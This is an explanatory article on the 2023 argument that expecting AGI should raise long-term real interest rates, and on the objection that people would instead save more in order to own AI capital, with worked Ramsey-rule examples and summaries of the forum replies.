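# The "save to own the AI" objection to the interest-rate argument about AGI

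## Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates, according to the 2023 post

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AGI within a few decades. Because rates were low, they concluded that either AGI was far off or the markets were wrong. Some readers on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong, where the three had posted the piece, replied that anyone who expects AGI has reason to save more, in order to own capital when it arrives, and that more saving lowers rates. If this "saving objection" is correct, low rates are poor evidence that AGI is far away.

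The post combines a macroeconomic argument with the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect all public information. The macroeconomic argument describes how people who expect AGI would save and borrow, and how their choices would affect interest rates. On its own, this argument makes a low interest rate evidence only about what investors believe. The EMH gives other people a reason to take that belief seriously as a forecast.

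### What sets a real interest rate

A bank that pays 5% on a deposit while prices rise by 2% leaves its depositor with about 3% more purchasing power after a year. The 5% is the nominal interest rate and the 3% is the real one. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, the real rate is the one that matters for borrowing, lending and investment. Nobody knows future inflation when a loan begins, so real rates over several decades were long a matter of guesswork. Inflation-linked government bonds, which the United States began issuing in 1997, mostly solved this problem because their payouts rise with consumer prices, which makes their yield close to a real rate from the start. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on these bonds. The 30-year yield is roughly the rate at which a person in 2023 could trade spending power in that year for spending power in 2053.

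Savers supply funds and want compensation for waiting, while firms demand funds and will pay up to what their investments earn. Brookings' *The Hutchins Center Explains* illustrates the savers' side with the number of servings of baklava a person would want tomorrow in return for giving up one today. An impatient person would want more, and so would someone who expects a pay rise, because they expect to have plenty of baklava tomorrow anyway. Central banks steer short-term rates, but over decades the real rate depends on things like growth and productivity, so the argument concerns 30-year bonds rather than the Federal Reserve's next decision.

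The argument builds on the behavior in the pay-rise case, which economists call consumption smoothing. People save or borrow to shift spending from times when they are rich to times when they are poor. They do this because marginal utility, the benefit of one more dollar of spending, normally falls as a person grows richer. A student who is sure of a well-paid job next year gains more from $1,000 now than from $1,000 then, and will borrow if a bank allows it. If everyone were in the student's position, many would want to borrow and few to lend, so the interest rate would rise until enough of them changed their minds. Halperin, interviewed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), compared savings to apples, whose price rises when the supply shrinks. He added that firms borrowing to build data centers also push rates up by increasing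 the demand for savings, though the 2023 post's argument rests on the supply.

### The Ramsey rule

The post contains a single equation, which economists call the Ramsey rule after Frank Ramsey, who derived it in 1928:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon, and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future, and it includes the chance that they will not live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how much people care about smoothing their spending. The higher σ is, the faster marginal utility falls as they grow richer.

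Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. With growth of 2% a year, the rule gives a real interest rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. Their benchmark for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, is 30% growth a year, which gives a rate of 1% + 30% = 31%. In the bond data they collected, real rates had never gone above 5%.

The 31% can be derived from the case of a person who will spend 30% more next year than this year. With σ at 1, marginal utility is inversely proportional to spending, so a dollar next year benefits this person only as much as about 77 cents would today. To break even, they need $1.30 back for each dollar they lend, plus about a cent for impatience. At any lower rate, people would rather spend now or borrow. But an economy cannot use next year's goods this year, so when everybody tries to borrow at once, they only bid up the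 rate. The size of the jump depends heavily on σ. A value of 0.5 would give 16% and a value of 2 would give 61%, but both rates are far outside anything in the data.

This calculation assumes that growth is certain and that everyone shares in it. The post predicts that inequality would dampen the effect but not remove it. According to the post, the same logic holds whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, as long as consumption ends up high before the bond matures.

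### Extinction risk

AGI might also kill everyone. Researchers call an AI "unaligned" if it pursues goals that conflict with human values, and the post treats unaligned transformative AI as the end of humanity. A household that doubts anyone will be alive in ten years has little reason to save for then. In the Ramsey rule, a higher chance of death therefore raises ρ, which raises interest rates, as expected growth does.

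In the post's example, humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within a year, and income is unchanged if it survives. At a real interest rate of zero, someone who borrows $10 for a year expects to repay $5, because there is a 50% chance that the loan never has to be repaid. Borrowing remains a good deal until the real rate reaches 100%, when the borrower repays $20 if humanity survives, or $10 on average.

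The authors prefer bonds to shares as a gauge of expectations because hope for aligned AI and fear of unaligned AI would both raise interest rates. A high share price for Alphabet, which owns the AI lab DeepMind, could reflect the hope but not the fear. Even good news about AI might lower share prices, since it would raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce the present value of future profits.

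The post relies on studies of individuals because a literature search found almost no evidence on extinction and interest rates. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives. In a second Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and found that a longer expected life led to more investment in crops and livestock. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism within a household, but, as the post acknowledges, they do not establish it for an economy-wide interest rate.

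Wars and depressions are not a valid test of whether extinction risk raises real interest rates through ρ, because that effect requires a catastrophe that leaves no one to enjoy the savings. A disaster that leaves survivors poor gives people a reason to save more in advance (precautionary saving), and the post accepts that such risks probably lower real rates.

### The model with uncertain timing

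Chow and colleagues also built a model in which both the date of AGI and its outcome are uncertain. The yearly probabilities of transformative AI come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts it from trends in computing power. They are 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If the technology arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and humanity dies out, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. In the other 85% of cases, growth jumps to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. σ and ρ keep their earlier values.

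With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, the sum of the Ramsey formula's two terms, 1% and 1.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, it gives 5.9%. The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year.

The yield comes out at 5.9% rather than nearer 31% because a buyer values a bond's payment most in the outcomes where money is scarce. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply about a 37% chance that no transformative AI arrives within thirty years, and in that case a dollar in 2053 is still valuable. In most of the remaining 63%, it is worth almost nothing to its owner, who is either dead or, after a decade or two of 30% growth, many times richer. A buyer who expects the payment to matter only 37% of the time will pay only about 37% as much for it. Over thirty years, that discount adds roughly 3.5 percentage points to the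 annual yield.

The same arithmetic explains why raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. In this model, a saved dollar loses almost as much value if the saver becomes very rich as it does if the saver dies.

Timing matters much more, as the authors found when they varied it:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the model's 30-year real rate |
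|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's probabilities) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The model overpredicts interest rates: even without AI, it gives 2.8%, against an actual rate of 1.6%. The post attributes this gap to the model's simplicity, notes that precautionary saving would lower the predicted level, and asks readers to focus on the three-point difference that AI makes. That is reasonable for large differences but less so for small ones, because the 1.2-point gap is bigger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The 30-year rate had also risen by two points during 2022 alone, which the post puts down to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. It would therefore be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors gave transformative AI a 20% chance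 by 2043 or no chance at all. A 50% chance within five or ten years would be easier to detect, and the post's firmest claim is accordingly that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within the next ten years.

### Long timelines or mispriced bonds

Long-term bond yields were also low outside the US. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, and Austria's 100-year bond yielded less than 3% before inflation. Chow and colleagues draw two possible conclusions from bond prices in January 2023. If the prices are right, transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, and people who forecast it sooner should expect it later. Otherwise, investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come, and long-term bonds are overpriced.

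The authors lean towards the first because of the EMH. They hold that a price is the best guess available, though not always right, because anyone who could see that it was too high would sell until it no longer was. As one example, they cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that the shares of lithium producers had jumped 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while the shares of firms producing other candidate metals had stayed flat. Alchian inferred that the bomb used lithium and circulated a paper saying so at the RAND research institute until its leadership suppressed it.

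A reader who prefers the second conclusion could profit by betting on falling bond prices, or could borrow while interest rates are low and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research. The authors roughly estimate that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by $1 trillion. They warn that the bet is risky because rates could fall further before they rise, and a sudden takeover by unaligned AI would leave nobody time to collect the profits.

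Some commenters on Chow and colleagues' post disputed the efficient market hypothesis (EMH). One thought that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so prices could not reflect one. Another replied that people have a large incentive to look for important probabilities they are ignoring. The interest-rate argument could also fail if investors expect AGI and price bonds sensibly, but the Ramsey rule misdescribes what people with that expectation do with their money. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that any test of whether prices are correct also tests the theory of what correct prices would be, a principle Chow and colleagues also mention.

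The post won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023), and it became an academic paper in November 2023. In that paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) state more explicitly what the argument requires. (Their σ is the inverse of the post's.) They conclude that growth raises real rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. It might not do so if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbors', or if a stream of new goods keeps extra money useful however rich everyone becomes. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues for a version of the second exception, that people may want to save more for a future in which AGI greatly improves what a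 dollar can buy. Still, economists who have taken up the argument generally accept its starting point. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) gives the same reasoning, that a richer future lowers the value of extra consumption and so raises real rates.

The saving objection is to the argument's claim that people who expect to be rich will save less. That claim is hard to dispute for the student with a job waiting, whose income will rise whether or not the student saves. It is less obvious for someone who owns no machines or shares and expects AGI to enrich the people who do.

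## The comments that gave reasons to save more, and the replies

Chow and colleagues' post had drawn 124 comments on the EA Forum by the time a curator featured it, and there was a separate thread on LessWrong. Most of the argument was about whether bond traders think about AGI at all, and how anyone who does could profit. The saving objection came up in passing, often in a comment on another subject. Some of its supporters were advising people who expect AGI to save more, while others were predicting that interest rates would stay low or fall. The advice does not establish the prediction, because savers can buy shares instead of bonds, and other people may be spending more.

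### Advice to save more

A user called sapphire came closest to the usual form of the objection. The user recommended buying shares in Microsoft, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung, and ASML, which builds chip-making machines, instead of betting against bonds. In the same comment, sapphire wrote that anyone who expects aligned AI should probably "consume much less", because inequality might get locked in and returns to capital (what the owners of machines, data centers or shares earn) might soar. If returns soared, each dollar saved would buy far more later. The comment didn't explain why inequality might get locked in, but presumably, if machines do all the work, nobody can earn their way up, so what people own when AGI arrives permanently settles their position. The comment included no prediction about interest rates.

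The replies to sapphire were all about the share tips, and none took up the advice to consume less. Joel Becker, another reader, pointed to a companion post in which the authors argue that share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines. When sapphire answered that Microsoft already owned part of OpenAI, Basil Halperin replied that some other private company might develop AGI.

Other comments in the thread gave reasons to doubt that owners of capital would gain so much. One commenter's friend in private equity did not dispute short timelines but would not call OpenAI undervalued at $30 billion, because Google, Meta and Anthropic were close behind. Another comment quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that capital does not capture most of the gains from truly fundamental innovations, and who asked whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. Like sapphire, Cowen doubted that AI would raise real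 rates, but for the opposite reason. Under the LessWrong copy of Chow and colleagues' post, one commenter expected the creator of a superintelligence to absorb nearly all economic value while everyone else's holdings fell towards zero, but concluded only that interest rates would depend on what that creator wanted. Another objected that a company cannot outcompete everybody and still have customers to trade with.

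Another commenter, who posted the same thoughts on both forums, said that if they learned humanity's future was assured, they would discount the future less and invest as much as possible, to have more influence over the long period ahead. They were mainly disputing the post's suggestion that aligned AI could lower share prices, but they also questioned how a safe future and extinction could have the same effect on discounting. Discounting the future less changes little by itself, since cutting ρ from the post's 1% to zero would lower the predicted rate under 30% growth only from 31% to 30%. The wish for influence is harder to dismiss, because it may not fade with wealth as the wish for another meal or a bigger house does. Ozzie Gooen made a similar point about greed. He expected some people to want to be a hundred times "fantastically rich", not just twice, and noted that when new resources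 opened up in the past, some people rushed to take as large a share as they could.

Becker, who is thanked for help with the post but is not one of its authors, answered the comment about influence. The commenter had complained that the post recommends both spending now and betting against bonds, which pays off later. Becker replied that a believer should first run down their savings faster than they otherwise would, without borrowing, because loans cost more than using one's own money. The remaining savings should not be in inflation-linked government bonds, since the believer expects real rates to rise. The believer should borrow only when the savings are gone. This removes the apparent contradiction, but it assumes that the believer will have less use for money after AGI, which the commenter and Gooen disputed.

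One commenter linked to 800 years of interest rates from the Bank of England and thought their relationship with growth looked negative. Benjamin Todd asked for a theoretical reason, and the commenter quoted a friend's warning about borrowing. The friend was thinking of Robin Hanson's scenario, in which computer emulations of human brains do most of the work, or any other future in which labor becomes worthless. People would then have only the capital they owned, and would regret having borrowed to consume. Todd agreed that AGI could make people want to save more. Besides the loss of future wages, he mentioned that people might live longer, that AGI might make it easier to turn money into wellbeing, and that high interest rates can themselves reward saving. This last reason assumes that rates have already risen.

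Worrying about future wages can lead people with ordinary preferences to save more. The student with a job waiting borrows because next year will be better, and by the same logic a translator who expects to lose all her work should save. Chow and colleagues replied only to the historical data, which they consider unreliable because the estimates of inflation expectations and default risk are poor. They think, for example, that some of the apparent jumps in safe rates during the Napoleonic Wars reflect fear of default. A LessWrong commenter did question the need to save for a longer life. People save for old age partly because human care is expensive and necessities might become more expensive, and capable robots could remove both reasons.

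A commenter on LessWrong also disputed the claim that people who fear extinction will spend more, borrowing the card-game principle that a losing player should assume the next card will be the one they need. Suppose Alice gives the world a 50% chance of ending tomorrow, and Bob offers her $1 million today for her $1.5 million vacation home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. On the post's reasoning she gains $250,000 on average, because half the time she never gives up the house. The commenter pointed out that if the world ends she has nothing either way, and if it survives she is $500,000 poorer. The deal is good only if she would get a lot of enjoyment from having $1 million for a day.

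A second commenter worked through a less extreme case, in which Alice has $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year, and learns there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. With σ at 1 and an interest rate of zero, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterwards if she survives. This large change in spending raises her expected lifetime utility by only about half a percent, and the commenter thought she would not bother if shifting the money cost her any interest. If most people behaved like this Alice, fear of extinction would move interest rates much less than the post predicts.

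### Claims about interest rates

A commenter who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund gave five reasons why even a widely accepted AI boom would probably not show up in government bond yields. The fourth was that the gains will probably go to a small slice of the population. Rich people save most of each extra dollar, so a surge in their wealth is generally thought to push rates down. If everyone shared in the boom, the trader thought, rates might well rise for the reason the post gives. The trader also thought software that costs nothing to copy would require less borrowing than, for example, a fleet of humanoid robots.

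The post itself makes two arguments against this in a paragraph on inequality. The first is that asset prices roughly reflect an average across investors, weighted by wealth. Chow and colleagues argue that if only a few people become extremely rich, those few will dominate the interest rate, and they will want to spend some of their fortune early. The second is that the whole economy could not grow 30% a year without benefits throughout it.

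On the first argument, the trader is describing people whom AI has already made rich and who cannot spend all their money, while the authors mean people who expect to become rich and want to spend in advance. An engineer with shares in an AI start-up could be expecting wealth this year and have more than she can spend in ten years' time, and a 30-year bond covers both periods.

Seth Benzell, an economist, suggested that income was already shifting towards people who save a lot, especially a growing and thrifty middle class in Asia. In his simulations of the world economy, interest rates keep falling until 2050 if automation continues at its historical pace. They are still lower than today at five times that pace, but end up almost 50% higher at ten times. Halperin replied that such trends amount to a lower ρ, which could take at most one percentage point off the post's estimates. Benzell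 countered that ρ could be negative, since people may care more about spending in retirement than in youth. He had not simulated how rates would change now if everyone expected a burst of automation in thirty years, the case the post considers.

Another commenter, apparently the economist Phil Trammell, said it was "not so clear" that explosive growth must benefit everybody, which was the authors' second argument. Investors care about the growth of their own consumption, and they might be certain that AI will speed up the economy but fear that it will enrich a handful of other people and leave them poor. A small chance of becoming poor can outweigh a large chance of becoming rich, because the marginal utility of a saved dollar can never fall below zero but can rise without limit. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of becoming ten times richer and a 10% chance of becoming ten times poorer. With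 σ at 1, a future dollar is worth a tenth as much as a dollar today in the first case and ten times as much in the second, or 1.09 times as much on average. This person would pay slightly more for a safe bond than someone whose income will never change.

The post tested a milder case, a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053. This reduced the rise in the 30-year rate from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. The commenter said this cancelled most of AI's effect, but by the post's figures it cancelled only about a third. The model includes no scenario in which people become poorer, and the commenter thought even a small chance of one could cancel the rest.

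Halperin agreed that low rates are consistent with investors giving some probability to transformative AI and some, possibly smaller, to "a second dark age". He found the combination unlikely, asked what could cause such a collapse, and left readers to judge. One reader noted that the philosopher William MacAskill had given long stagnation a 35% chance in his book *What We Owe the Future*, while a group of professional forecasters put it at 5%. Both Halperin's answer and these numbers are about the whole economy doing badly, and don't cover the fear behind much of the saving objection, which is that an investor could end up poor during a boom. The commenter suggested looking for signs of this fear in the equity premium, which is the expected return on shares minus the safe rate. It should be rising if investors hold bonds as insurance, and the commenter thought that it was, though only weakly.

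More ordinary fears could also keep rates down. A commenter whom the curator identifies as Jan thought it unrealistic to trade as if 30% growth and extinction were the only two outcomes. In the next ten years people may worry more about losing their jobs to automation, the disruption of whole industries, or war, and many would then save more and borrow less. This is precautionary saving, which the post accepts for disasters that leave survivors. Halperin told another commenter that the post was about growth rising roughly tenfold, or death, and that its logic applies less forcefully to smaller changes. This reply narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because a 30-year yield reflects the years of layoffs as well as any boom that follows them.

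The curator listed Jan's point among the main disagreements with the post. Trevor Chow, who posts as tmychow, replied by pointing to the authors' summary of their replies. Its three headings are whether traders are aware of AGI, stocks versus bonds, and other empirical evidence, and none of them is about saving. Chow also repeated that people with short timelines should be "saving less or borrowing more".

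Another version of the objection claims only that interest rates won't rise, not that they will fall. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Chow and colleagues' post expected wealthy believers in AGI to invest what they could in AI assets. They would affect Treasury yields only if they borrowed heavily to buy more, and large loans are hard to get and risky when the collateral can lose value. On the EA Forum, another commenter argued that believers would buy shares in semiconductor, cloud and AI companies because these offered a better return than a bet on interest rates. The commenter estimated that investors acting on the expectation of AGI by the 2030s had less than $1 trillion in total. Skeptics would sell to them, so even share prices might not move much.

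Becker thought smart traders would not keep ignoring bonds in this way, and that a mass move into technology shares at the expense of interest-rate trades was "not a stable equilibrium". The effect on yields depends largely on where the believers get the money. If they sell government bonds to buy Nvidia shares, yields rise, as the post predicts, but if they cut back on restaurants and holidays instead, there are no bond sales to push yields up.

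### Later discussion in 2023

A week after the post appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded that he was unsure whether people who expect AGI should spend or accumulate. He wrote that having cash at the right moment could become enormously valuable in a period of rapid change, and that if real rates are going to rise sharply, that is when one wants to be holding capital. He had also taken out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, partly because of AI. Borrowing long-term to keep more money invested does not increase consumption, so it does not reduce overall saving.

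In the comments under his post, a reader asked for a simple explanation of why AI would raise interest rates. Another summarized the post's reasoning and said it seemed to assume that aligned AGI will benefit people regardless of how much capital they own. sapphire's advice assumes that the benefits will depend on capital. A third reader thought present differences in wealth would probably disappear if people survived, which would make saving for a better position pointless.

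In the same discussion, James Miller described how rates could fall without anyone saving more. If firms expect AI to become very good at making some product within five years, they will cancel plans for factories that would soon be obsolete and borrow less, which lowers interest rates. Another reader thought the same uncertainty might discourage students from investing in skills such as translation or accounting.

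In April a former McKinsey consultant argued on the EA Forum that interest rates could stay low even with AGI close. Informed investors would gain nothing from a bet that pays out when money no longer matters, so they would just spend a little more. To move rates, something like tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save and believe that AGI makes their savings less valuable. The consultant noted that they might instead think AGI makes their savings more valuable, if they expected to lose their jobs without sharing in the new prosperity.

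The researcher Carl Shulman objected to the idea that believers cannot profit. He said that people who saw AI coming had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI, and that many investors he knew were betting on AI shares because the returns were better than on interest-rate bets. These investors gave some weight to the possibility that property rights would survive AGI. For instance, governments racing to build AGI would have reason to promise payment to whoever supplied the chips and talent. The consultant agreed, and added a note to the post that investors with short timelines may still have a use for savings.

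Shulman thought that owning AI could be profitable, but he did not use this to explain low interest rates. He judged from investors' public statements and his own conversations with them that the people who control most of the money in AI shares did not expect AGI soon with enough confidence to invest on it, and that this was even more true of the far larger bond market. Exceptions such as the fund manager Cathie Wood had too little capital to set prices. He saw no point in asking whether investors might expect AGI despite low rates when one could find out directly that most did not.

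## When saving to own AI lowers the interest rate, and when it does not

If most investors did come to expect AGI, their desire to own capital might or might not keep interest rates down. A small example, invented for this reference, shows when it would.

### A worked example

Two people each have 50 to spend this year. They know that AI will raise their total income by 30% next year, from 100 to 130, and that most of it will go to one of them. The AI owner will have 110 and the worker 20. Both have logarithmic utility, which is the case σ = 1, and a discount factor of 0.99, so they value a benefit next year at 99% of the same benefit now. Each is content with their saving when

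next year's spending ÷ this year's spending = 0.99 × (1 + r)

If the left side is smaller than the right, the person gains by saving more.

Suppose the two can lend to each other freely. They face the same interest rate, so both choose the same growth in spending. That growth has to be 30%, because their combined income grows by 30%. Then 1.3 = 0.99 × (1 + r), and r is about 31%. At that rate, the worker's 20 next year is worth 15.2 today, which gives her 65.2 in all. She spends 32.8 now and saves 17.2, more than a third of this year's income. The owner borrows the 17.2, spends 67.2 now, and repays 22.6 next year.

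The worker is following the advice in the objection. Since nothing here is uncertain, lending to the owner is equivalent to buying about a fifth of next year's AI income. But the interest rate is the same as if each of them were going to have 65, because the owner is as eager to borrow as the worker is to save.

Now suppose the owner cannot borrow. He would pay up to 122% interest, but nobody will lend to him, so the worker has no one to lend to. She stops wanting to save when the interest rate r satisfies 20 ÷ 50 = 0.99 × (1 + r), which gives about −60%. In practice, she would store goods rather than accept that rate, and this option keeps the rate from falling much below zero. At a rate of zero, she would save about 15.

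Even a partial limit on the owner's borrowing can make the interest rate fall sharply. He would choose to borrow 17.2 at 31%, but if he can borrow only 15, the rate is about 2%.

In a third version, each person has an even chance of becoming the owner, and no one sells insurance. A unit of spending is worth 1/50 = 0.02 to each of them today. Next year it will be worth 1/110 or 1/20, which averages 0.0295, or 1.48 times as much. The safe rate therefore solves 1 = 0.99 × 1.48 × (1 + r), giving about −32%, ignoring storage. If the two could agree in advance to share the 130 equally, the rate would be 31% again.

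| Case | Safe rate |
|---|---|
| Free lending | 31% |
| Owner cannot borrow | −60%, or about zero with storage |
| Unknown owner, no insurance | −32%, or about zero with storage |

In every row of the table, somebody wants to save for a poorer future, but whether that lowers the interest rate depends on borrowing limits and uninsured risk. Uninsured risk can keep the rate low even when the bad outcome has less than a 50% chance. With a one-in-four chance of ending up with 20 and a three-in-four chance of 110, average income grows by 75%, yet the safe rate is below 5%.

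In their academic paper, Chow and colleagues discuss a model in which nobody can borrow and each person's income risk is unrelated to the size of the economy. With σ defined as it is here, the interest rate in that model is r = ρ + σg − γ, where γ reflects the risk facing whoever most wants to save. Growth still raises the rate as much as before, but from a lower starting point, so ordinary job insecurity cannot cancel the effect of AI. For the rate to stay the same, AGI itself has to increase γ, by about 28 percentage points if growth goes from 2% to 30% and σ is 1. In the coin-toss example, γ rises because AI brings both the boom and the risk of missing it.

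How closely real investors resemble the two people depends on what they own. Someone with listed AI shares can sell a few and spend the money, which has the same effect as borrowing. A founder with locked-up shares or an engineer counting on future bonuses cannot. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post noted that nobody makes unsecured consumption loans that are repaid mostly after 15 years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. The post's argument that the future rich will dominate the interest rate assumes that they can spend some of their wealth before it arrives.

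Insurance against losing out from AGI is also hard to buy, but shares in every plausible winner are a partial substitute. If the worker and the owner had each held half of the AI from the start, there would have been no risk to insure. Widespread saving to own AI could therefore raise the safe rate by reducing the fear that was holding it down. Government redistribution could do the same. In an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "extremely plausible" that a state would try to nationalize transformative AI and distribute the benefits. In the example, a guaranteed transfer of 45 from the owner to the worker leaves each with 65, and the rate is 31% whether or not they can borrow.

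### Saving more and switching investments

The worker in the example could only lend or store goods. Suppose she could also buy a machine that was certain to return 30%. Then neither she nor anyone else would lend at 2%. A bond that pays 102 next year costs 100 when its yield is 2%, but if people could buy such a machine, nobody would buy the bond until its price fell to about 78, where it would also yield 30%. Investors who sell bonds to buy AI shares also push bond prices down.

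A low safe rate can coexist with very profitable capital only if something keeps investors from treating safe bonds and capital as substitutes. Regulation does this to some extent. As one commenter pointed out, many government bonds belong to banks and pension funds that have to hold them or pay little attention to their returns. But the main obstacle is risk. If AI capital might pay 60% or nothing, an investor who fears getting nothing may want bonds as well. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which the safe rate is close to zero despite rapid growth. People may also accept a lower return on capital than on loans if they want capital for the position it will give them after AGI, as they do in a model by Maresca (2025).

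Cutting other spending to buy AI shares adds to total saving, which by itself lowers the return savers can get. How far the return falls depends on how much new investment needs funding. In a column carried by the *Deccan Herald*, Tyler Cowen predicts that AI will raise real rates, although a commenter had quoted him as doubting it. He expects an AI boom to create extremely high demand for capital spending, and he regards the productivity of capital as a major influence on real rates.

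### High returns and share prices

Whether high returns make people save more depends on σ. Consider someone with 100 to spread over two years, no other income and no impatience. With a return of zero, they save 50. If savings will instead quadruple, they have a reason to save more, because each unit saved buys four later, and a reason to save less, because a smaller sum is enough for a comfortable second year. When σ is 1, these effects cancel and they still save 50. When σ is 0.5 they save 80, and when it is 2 they save only 33. People who expect future wages have a further reason to save more when the interest rate rises, because those wages are then worth less today.

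The same parameter determines what AGI does to share prices, and so how expensive it is to own AI. A common formula for the price of a share is

P = D/(r − g)

where D is the dividend and g is the rate at which dividends grow, forever. For the stock market as a whole, dividends can be assumed to grow as fast as the economy. The Ramsey rule then gives r = ρ + σg, and substituting it in gives

P = D/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

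With σ at 1, the higher dividends and the higher discount rate cancel, so at ρ = 1% the price is 100 times dividends however fast the economy grows. Keeping ρ at 1% but setting σ to 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price from about 33 times dividends to about 3. With σ at 0.9, raising growth from 2% to 5% increases the price from 125 times dividends to 200, and at 10% growth the formula no longer gives a finite price.

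Chow and colleagues make this argument in their appendix, but both there and in a later comment they reverse the condition, saying that growth lowers share prices when σ is below 1. The ambiguity they describe remains, because economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1. According to the appendix, the economist John Cochrane thinks faster growth lowers share prices in practice.

If σ is 2, a person who saves to own AI by buying the whole market before other investors expect AGI loses about 90% when those investors change their minds, unless dividends have jumped in the meantime. A person who buys afterwards earns 61% a year. The best time to save would then be after interest rates had risen, which fits Mowshowitz's remark about having cash at the right moment. Individual companies could do better than the market. One reader of the appendix expected chipmakers' shares to rise relative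 to other shares, whatever happened to the overall level. Under the main post, a reader concluded that investors should move from bonds to shares, and someone replied that they could also switch to short-term bonds or invest less.

### Saving for influence

If people's wish for influence does not fade as they get richer, they have a low σ in the Ramsey rule. In the extreme case, σ = 0, the rule becomes r = ρ, and the interest rate is 1% whether growth is 2% or 30%. Such people would lend all they had at any rate above 1% and borrow all they could at any rate below it. If there were enough of them with enough money, they would prevent the entire rise in rates that the post predicts. But they would not make rates fall, because faster growth gives them no new reason to save.

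These savers would also drive AI share prices up sharply, because they would keep buying until the expected return on the shares fell to about 1%. This version of the objection therefore implies both low interest rates and very expensive shares. If new data centers kept offering a guaranteed 30% return, these savers would put all their money into them, and the safe rate could not stay at 1%.

The wish for influence also does not combine well with the fear of ending up poor. In the standard model, σ measures both dislike of risk and the wish to smooth spending, so a person with a low σ cares little about insurance. The table shows the earlier example with different values of σ, ignoring storage.

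| σ | Both incomes certain to grow 30% | Even odds of 110 or 20, no insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 15% | −10% |
| 1 | 31% | −32% |
| 2 | 71% | −69% |

(These are exact one-year figures, so they differ somewhat from the Ramsey rule's 16% and 61%.) The fear of poverty is strongest in the people who would otherwise have pushed rates up the most. Chow and colleagues note that more elaborate models treat smoothing and risk separately, so one person could have both motives.

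### New things to buy

For rates to fall without any fear of poverty, a dollar has to become more useful after AGI than it is now. Decker thinks better products could have this effect, and gives the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better.

The argument works less well for inflation-linked bonds than for ordinary dollars. Statisticians try to count a better television at the same price as a price cut, and when they do, an inflation-linked bond pays out less. The argument needs products that provide something no quantity of the old ones could. Trammell, who raised this possibility under the 2023 post, illustrates it in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* with a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Economists there could measure how quickly people tire of extra horses, but they would learn little from this about the value of money once there was something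 else to buy.

The idea is older than the argument about AI and interest rates. In the model in *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019), growth in the number of product groups raises future marginal utility, which makes people save more and lowers the safe rate. Trammell argues similarly, in a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that people can tire quickly of more of the same and still save a lot because they expect new products. Chow and colleagues point out that the prospect of extinction would raise interest rates even if new goods kept marginal utility high forever.

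New goods would also have to raise the benefit of spending very quickly to lower the interest rate. If they increase the benefit of a given amount of spending by n percent a year, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + σg − n. With growth of 30% and σ at 1, n has to be 28% a year to keep the rate at 3%, and higher to lower it.

New goods can also reduce g itself. In an example from Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows 1% a year. People are better off, but as they tire of food and spend more on music, measured growth falls towards 1%. AI could in principle transform life without producing the 30% growth that the 2023 post assumes. Trammell's median guess, however, is that growth after AGI peaks at about ten times its present rate, which is close to the post's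 benchmark.

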